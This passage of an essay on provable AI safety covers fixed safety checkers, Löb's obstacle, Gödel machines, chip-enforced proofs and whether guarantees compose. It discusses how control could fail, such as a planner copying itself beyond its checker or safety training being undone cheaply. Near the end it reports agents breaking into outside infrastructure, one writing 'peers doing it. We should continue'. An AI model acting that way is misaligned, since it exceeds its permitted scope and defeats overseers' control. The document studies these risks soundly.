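If a rewrite takes time, water keeps flowing in while the planner sends no proposals, but the fallback valve keeps the level safe. These three checks cover every version the planner could become, even though different versions may choose different outflows.

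Theorem 7 doesn't apply to this system, because no safe version has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a builder may avoid the theorem by restricting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. But the set doesn't have to be small, since the tank's builder bans changes to one simple component and permits infinitely many other changes.

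Like the interpreter's gate, the checker must be impossible to tamper with or bypass. To protect the checker's memory, a builder would need results like the proofs that the seL4 kernel enforces its access rules. If the planner could copy itself to another computer, the copy would have no checker.

How limiting the restriction is depends on the reason for changing the checker. Suppose the AI discovers that the inflow never exceeds 3 units in the dry season. A checker that used this fact would require only u ≥ x − 97, so the operators could keep the tank fuller. However, nobody can derive the new rule from the old world model, which allows an inflow of 8. People would have to confirm the discovery and change the model.

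The AI loses no planning ability, but it can't act on new knowledge about what is safe until somebody approves it. For a tank, this wastes a little water. But people may want a research AI mainly for its new knowledge about the world, and approving each discovery could take a great deal of their time.

### Changes that come with proofs

A more flexible rule lets any part of the system change if the change comes with a proof that it preserves the invariant. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working example, an interpreter that lets a running program change the interpreter's rules. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean, that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that worked before still gives the same result.

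One accepted change lets programs use a number as a function. The expression (2 3 4) now returns 24, the product of the three numbers, while (+ 1 2) still returns 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. It has no such proof, so the interpreter's gate rejects it.

If each accepted change preserves the old results, then by induction so does any series of changes. The induction requires certificates that cover the step from one version to the next, as Amin's do. Gumbau Mezquita writes that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never adds up to a certificate of persistence, which is true if each certificate covers only the current version.

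Amin's design even allows changes to the gate's criteria, but only through another gate one level up. The example is tiny and its guarantee covers old results, not harm, but it shows that a system can repeatedly rewrite its own rules without losing a proved property.

Such a gate will reject some good changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every update. Hiding the gate's code makes the constructed update harder to find, but it still exists.

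A gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements will never accept a false improvement if its rules of proof are sound. Moser and colleagues show that it also misses infinitely many real improvements. An algorithm can list every update the gate would accept, but no algorithm can list all the real improvements and nothing else. The gate could still accept infinitely many improvements, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those it misses include any that people would want.

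### Supervisors that need supervisors

Another option is to have a second AI supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to check everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI. If the supervisor also modifies itself, Theorem 7 applies to it too, so it needs its own supervisor, which needs another. However many levels people add, nobody has certified the top one. He applies this argument to several proposals for using AI to oversee AI, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth.

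The argument holds only if the supervisor is general and modifies itself. The tank's checker only compares two numbers, and its code never changes. A proof checker can also be far simpler than the AI that found the proof, and its designers don't have to let it rewrite itself. The series of supervisors can therefore stop after one level, at a small program that people have verified.

The argument is much stronger when the supervisor is a large trained model that its developers keep retraining. In that case, nobody has a safety proof for either the AI or its supervisor, and adding a third model wouldn't provide one.

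### Löb's theorem

A harder problem arises if a system has to approve a successor based on how the successor reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied this problem in the 2010s. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an AI can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because an AI that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about those actions in general terms.

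Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let L be a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that an algorithm can list, and let □φ mean "L proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If L proves (□φ → φ), then L proves φ.

We would expect □φ → φ to be true for every statement φ, since it means only that L is right about φ if it proves φ. But L can prove this only for statements that it can already prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

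1. Suppose L proves □φ → φ. Add the axiom "φ is false" to L and call the result L′. Then L′ proves that L does not prove φ.
2. If L does not prove φ, then L′ is consistent, because any contradiction derived from "φ is false" would amount to a proof of φ in L. L′ can carry out this argument too, so L′ proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, L′ must then be inconsistent. So L can derive a contradiction from "φ is false", which means that L proves φ.

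Now consider an agent that takes an action only after finding a proof in L that the action is safe. It could replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent tries to prove that every action b the successor takes will be safe:

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor takes action b, then L proves "b is safe".
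2. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent also needs "if L proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, L proves this second statement only if it already proves that b is safe.

The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each possible action is safe. It could do this for a short list of actions, but not for actions that only the successor will think of. It couldn't even use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself.

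The problem is clearest with dangerous actions. Suppose L proves that shutting the outlet of a nearly full tank is unsafe. Then the statement "if L proves that this action is safe, it is safe" can hold only if L never proves that the action is safe. To prove that statement, L would have to prove its own consistency.

If everything L proves is true, every action the successor takes is safe, but the agent can't prove this from L.

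The difficulty also arises outside formal proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic of knowledge or belief that becomes inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself in this way. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give each agent slightly stronger axioms than its successor. Let L₀ be the original axioms, and let L₁ be L₀ together with the assumption that everything L₀ proves is true. L₂ adds the same assumption about L₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in L₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in L₉, which can approve one that reasons in L₈. After ten replacements, the agent reasons in L₀ and can't approve a successor.

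Running out of levels may not matter in practice, because a builder could start at level 10¹⁰⁰. The more serious drawback is that no agent can approve a successor whose axioms are as strong as its own, even if the successor is better in every other way.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out one step of this kind in HOL4, a proof assistant used for real verification. They assumed that a certain very large infinite set exists, which is enough to build a mathematical model of HOL4's logic within that logic. This gave them the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". The principle doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because "provable" here means provable without that assumption. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they extended the method to a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

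Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for ways to stop the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they constructed two infinite series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a minimum strength fixed in advance.

But self-trust can fail in a different way if the agent has a task to complete. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that it or some successor eventually presses a button. It concludes that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't need to press the button today. Each successor reaches the same conclusion, and nobody ever presses the button. This goal is a liveness property because it only requires that the button be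 pressed eventually. A deadline would prevent the failure, because the last agent before the deadline couldn't leave the job to anyone else.

A builder can avoid the problem with a fixed outside checker that no version of the AI can alter. The checker allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof in L that the action is safe. The AI never has to prove that L is sound. The builder assumes this once, which implies that every action of every version is safe. Löb's theorem only prevents the AI from proving this from L itself. The builder needs no extra assumption, since a proof about the first version already relied on L being sound.

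This works because the checker approves actions instead of reasoners. If a successor tells an agent only that a proof exists, the agent has to get from "L proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", which Löb's theorem prevents. If the successor hands over the proof, the agent can check each step and reach the conclusion itself. But somebody has to find and check a proof for each action, while approving a successor would cover all its actions at once. An AI that controls an aircraft, for example, may not have time for a new proof before every movement.

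Another approach is to give up certainty. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties as they changed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

This may be closer to how real AI systems will work. Even Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. But small doubts add up over many replacements, as they do over many steps with an imperfect world model.

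### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003 by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an AI that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its starting software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. A proof searcher tests proofs until one shows that a particular rewrite will increase expected utility. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search.

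A Gödel machine has no permanently protected part. According to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, it could destroy its own proof searcher if it first proved that this would increase utility. Later changes would then need no proof. The proofs are about utility, so they protect people only to the extent that the utility function does.

Löb's theorem also limits which rewrites such a machine can justify. It might be able to prove directly that a faster sorting routine is useful. But if a rewrite is useful only because the new version will make further good rewrites, the machine would have to rely on the new version's proofs in general.

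Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine that improves itself in this way. "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents," which describes its best-known successor, argues that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained.

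This is a much weaker objection to safety proofs. It may be impossible to prove that a new tool helps a water tank's planner, but the checker keeps the level safe either way. A builder could therefore test whether a change is useful and require a proof only that it's safe.

### Replacing proofs with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests whether changes are useful instead of proving it, and that has no safety proof either. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. The agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents can stay too, because their descendants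 may be better.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best solution. Versions of the system that couldn't improve the agent making the changes or that kept no archive did worse.

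The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the 80 rounds, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The AI rewrote the program around the language model but did not retrain the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no harmful behavior. They warned that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation. One suggestion was to include a part that the system can't modify and that can stop the rest, which is the same idea as the tank's fixed checker.

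Moser and colleagues show how a system can get worse even though every update passes a test and nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose the first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. Its score rises to 1, although it now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the system scores 5 and can't solve the other five tasks at all. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit. A proved invariant can't decline this way, because every version has to meet the same condition in full.

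Test scores can also be a poor guide to which agent will produce the best successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well an agent codes and how much it can improve itself. Their system therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This leaves less time to test a change before it takes effect.

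The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that managed its archive and chose which agents to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. A builder who wanted a safety proof for such a system would have to put the checker where even this procedure could not change it.

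## Is one safe design enough when other designs are also in use?

Suppose a builder has a useful AI system with a correct safety proof, true assumptions and a checker that the system can never change. This establishes the one-design claim, but people who worry about advanced AI usually want something stronger:

∀p [ if anyone runs p, p is safe ]

Proving that one program is safe isn't enough, because other people may run other programs. For example, a verified checker on one water tank keeps that tank from flooding the street, but it doesn't control a neighbor's unverified tank. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions aren't sufficient unless people adopt them worldwide.

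One safe design could still lead to a safe world if it were good enough that everyone chose it, if it protected people from the unsafe systems that others run, or if governments permitted nothing else.

### Competing with unproved systems

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls building verified software instead of general AI "uncompetitive". He welcomes such software wherever it works better, but expects machine learning to stay ahead at what it does best, so people would keep using it for that.

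Tegmark and Omohundro disagree, arguing that neural networks are better at learning a method but not at carrying it out. A small change to a network's numbers makes a small change to its output, so training can improve the network gradually, while a search through all possible programs can't rely on gradual improvement. Once training has found a good method, ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently. This may be right, but somebody first has to extract the method, and so far researchers have done this only for small networks and simple tasks. A builder can also keep the network and put a verified checker around it, but then loses any useful actions the checker rejects.

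Cost matters as well as ability. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to skip any safety measure with a high "safety tax". They expect this tax to fall for verification, because most of the work goes into specifications and tools that later systems can reuse. Suppose that thorough testing costs $10 million per system, while verification costs $200 million once for the specification and tools, plus $1 million per system. Testing n systems would cost $10n million and verifying them would cost $(200 + n) million, so verification would be cheaper in total for 23 or more systems. A company that builds three systems would never recover the money, but an industry sharing the same tools could.

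Machine-written proofs have recently become cheaper, which supports the part of this argument about tools. The part about specifications is less certain, since a system with a new use may need a new specification and world model.

Someone who wants an AI to do what a safe design's specification forbids won't choose that design, even if it is cheap and capable. So competition can reduce the number of unsafe systems but not eliminate them.

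### Defending against the systems that remain

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, verified safeguards could stop the attack at the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer or the drones.

Some of these defenses don't require knowing anything about the attacker's AI. A proof that nobody can enter a server without valid credentials covers every message the server could receive, including messages from a superintelligent AI. Proving that an AI can't harm any server would be much harder, because the proof would need a model of every server in the world.

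Dalrymple and colleagues consider critical infrastructure, such as water supplies and power grids, an especially important use for verified systems. They point out that partial successes would be valuable even if the more ambitious proposals fail. But defenders have to protect everything that an attacker might target, including human bodies, which have no access controls to verify. A safeguard can also be useless even if it provably works as specified. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have provided little security, because the code was so easy to guess.

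### Chips that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro's main answer is to make proof compulsory. Providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only programs with a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. Unlike drug law, which a company can break by selling an unapproved drug, this rule would be enforced automatically because the hardware wouldn't run a program without the required proof.

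This brings back a rule about all programs. Let S be the safety standard:

1. ∀p [ if p runs on a controlled chip, the checker has accepted a proof that p meets S ]
2. ∀p [ if the checker has accepted a proof that p meets S, p meets S ]

Every program running on a controlled chip therefore meets S. Nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, which is also true for a single builder who runs only proved programs.

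A safe world also requires that all sufficiently powerful chips be controlled and that S be strong enough to rule out dangerous AI. If S required only that programs never crash, a very dangerous AI could satisfy it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that real computers have finitely many states. Their argument is correct in principle for a fixed computer, because a complete list of the states it can reach would serve as a proof. But the list might be too long for any computer to store, so failing to find a proof is not evidence of a flaw.

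The rule must also allow training, because Tegmark and Omohundro rely on neural networks to discover new methods. The required proof could be about the program that runs the training instead of the half-trained network. Like the proof about the interpreter with one output channel, it would show that the network stays isolated however the training turns out.

### What a chip can check

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could enforce such rules. ARIA commissioned the report, and Dalrymple and Ammann helped write it. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions would pass. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

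The processors could add up information without revealing the details. Suppose three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to training a model. Each processor signs a receipt for its share, and another processor combines these into a receipt for X + Y + Z. The final receipt shows only that the total was below some limit. The processors could also block a training run that exceeded the limit.

In Dalrymple's more ambitious original idea, the chips would enforce a set of rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip searching software for security holes can't detect whether its owner plans to repair or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced AI also can't yet be defined precisely enough to check automatically. And since nobody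 could justify complete trust in a new device, inspectors would need to visit the chips, which requires a register of owners and locations.

These are mostly problems with S. Checking the proofs would be comparatively easy. Tegmark and Omohundro say that a complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

The hardware isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most necessary for international treaties were the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Chip space is not the obstacle, since one design's 10,000 security blocks, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would together use under 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

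### Chips and models outside the rule

A mandate for new chips would not affect existing chips or AI models that people have already downloaded. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that compressed versions of such models can run on consumer hardware. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A single smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months.

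*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways to monitor existing hardware. Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could help find hidden data centers. But these methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

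Petrie and colleagues accept that their chips could govern only the most compute-intensive AI. One might reply that old chips will soon matter less. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. After four more years at that rate, training a leading model would take 256 times as much computation, far more than a stockpile of old chips could provide.

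The trouble with this reply is that a model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, while hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year. Most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller and more efficient models. Abilities that require a controlled data center today may therefore be available on uncontrolled chips later. Petrie and colleagues would keep the most advanced models encrypted so that they could run only on approved chips. This could prevent copying, but it could not stop someone else from developing a similar model independently.

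Countries that can make chips could also leave the agreement and start producing uncontrolled ones. Petrie and colleagues' simple game-theoretic model suggests that an agreement could be stable under three conditions:

- Others detect a violation soon enough to keep the violator's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less.
- Governments believe that an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.
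- They don't consider winning more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows why these numbers matter. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning be worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe be worth 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost the same as the value of keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, the value of breaking it would fall to about 0.68. But a government that saw no risk of catastrophe would put the value of breaking it at 1.125 in the first case and might well defect. The agreement depends on what governments believe about the danger, and chips can't enforce those beliefs.

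### Who would write the rules?

Whoever chose S would decide what every powerful computer could run. A government with that power could block dangerous AI, but also a competitor's product or a dissident's software.

Petrie and colleagues admit that the potential for abuse is significant. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", or rules about changing the rules, such as a fixed voting procedure. Both ideas would make it harder for one government to take control. But Petrie and colleagues doubt that early chips could restrict their own future rules, because somebody would have to define terms like "backdoor" formally and write permanent firmware without a mistake. The people in charge might also refuse to limit their own power.

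Approval by several major states would protect those states from each other more than it would protect everyone else. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer AI chips. For many of the others, downloadable models are one of the few ways to run advanced AI themselves. He argues that restricting these models without offering an alternative would push people towards unsupervised systems, and he would rather put the safeguards in the chips. That would keep the models available, but it would make it even more important who controls the chips.

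The chips could instead be used only to verify claims, with no ability to block anything. This would give governments much less power over other people's computers. But a program without a proof could then run, and somebody would have to notice and respond.

### What lawmakers require

Existing law is far from requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As Ansari describes them, these duties don't include a mathematical proof of safety. He adds that regulators rely on developers' own figures for the amount of computation.

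In November 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as a possible part of the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them. This requirement covers only a chip's location and does not address what the chip runs. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which might give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrived.

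Even chip-tracking requirements are controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips.

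### Two safe controllers and one overloaded line

Suppose that governments overcame all these difficulties and every AI system in use had a safety proof. The systems could still be unsafe together.

Two controllers share a power line. Each can draw up to 60% of the line's capacity, and each has a correct proof that it will never overload the line by itself. Let a and b be the two draws, as percentages of capacity. The line is safe if

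a + b ≤ 100

The proofs guarantee only that a ≤ 60 and b ≤ 60, so the total can reach 120. Each proof left out the other controller.

The standard remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write down what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, then prove that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions. The first controller guarantees a ≤ 60, which keeps the line safe only on the assumption that b ≤ 40. The second guarantees only b ≤ 60, so comparing the two reveals the mismatch. Limits of 60 and 40 would work, as would 50 and 50.

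Fixed limits waste capacity when one controller is idle. Each controller could instead measure the other's draw and take no more than what is left, up to 60. If they take turns, a + b ≤ 100 is an invariant, because only one draw changes at a time and it never exceeds the capacity the other leaves. If they act at the same moment, both can measure zero draw and take 60, for a total of 120. The joint proof therefore has to cover timing as well as amounts.

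The reasoning also has to avoid circularity. Suppose each controller guarantees to stay at or below 50 whenever the other does. If both draw 60, neither has broken its guarantee, because the condition was false for both. The reasoning works if each controller instead guarantees to stay at or below 50 at the next step, provided that the other has done so at every step so far. If both start at zero, then by induction both stay within the limit at every step.

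Finally, the proof needs a complete list of the line's users, since a third controller drawing 10% could overload it. Nobody has such a list for AI systems on the open internet. A circuit breaker needs no list because it cuts the power whenever the total exceeds 100. It protects the line from any number of controllers, including unproved ones, although everyone loses power when it trips. But this works only because the danger is a single quantity that a device can measure in time to act.

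Tegmark and Omohundro recognize the problem and want people to verify how critical systems work together as well as each system separately. They also hope that networks of enforceable contracts could make every participant pay the costs it imposes on others. For a power line, that could mean a higher price when demand is high. For most social harms, somebody would first have to work out how to measure the cost.

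### Can aligned systems form a harmful group?

In November 2026, Großmann made a similar argument about alignment, or whether an AI system behaves as people intend. He wrote that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group.

He cites several experiments. In one, Shen and colleagues built organizations of AI agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents that tended to conform drove a whole population towards the opposite of their own default opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, even without instructions to collude.

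Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the experiments are weak evidence about systems that meet their specifications. The power line example is better evidence, because both controllers fully meet their specifications and the line still fails.

But the line also shows that guarantees can combine if their builders design them to. Some combine without extra work. If every system provably never sends a message outside its own network, no group of those systems can send one either, because some member would have to send it. Combining guarantees is harder when the harm comes from the total or combination of several systems' actions.

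This distinction matters for an incident Großmann describes, in which AI agents broke into outside infrastructure. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A proof about that agent's judgment would have had to cover every possible influence from its peers. A verified barrier around each agent's network access would have worked whatever the others did, as long as the agents had no other way out.

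Combinations of harmless-looking help are harder to stop. In one of Großmann's examples, a group of hackers faces unfamiliar software. An AI explains how the software is organized, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each kind of help is acceptable alone, but together they may make the attack possible. If all the requests go to one system, a judge that examines the whole log might notice the pattern. If the hackers send each request to a different company's AI, no single log contains the whole pattern. To detect it, the companies would have to share their users' conversations, which would create the same problems of privacy and power as a register of chips.

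Großmann also argues that even if a group of AI systems is guaranteed to behave well, the same problem recurs when the group interacts with people and institutions. For example, AI can make it so easy to submit public comments and applications that the offices receiving them can't cope, even if every submission is legitimate. An office could limit the number it accepts, but other effects, such as a gradual change in people's opinions, have no obvious limit to enforce. Großmann therefore wants people to keep monitoring how AI affects society instead of relying on a single certification, and to prepare institutions to respond when something goes wrong.
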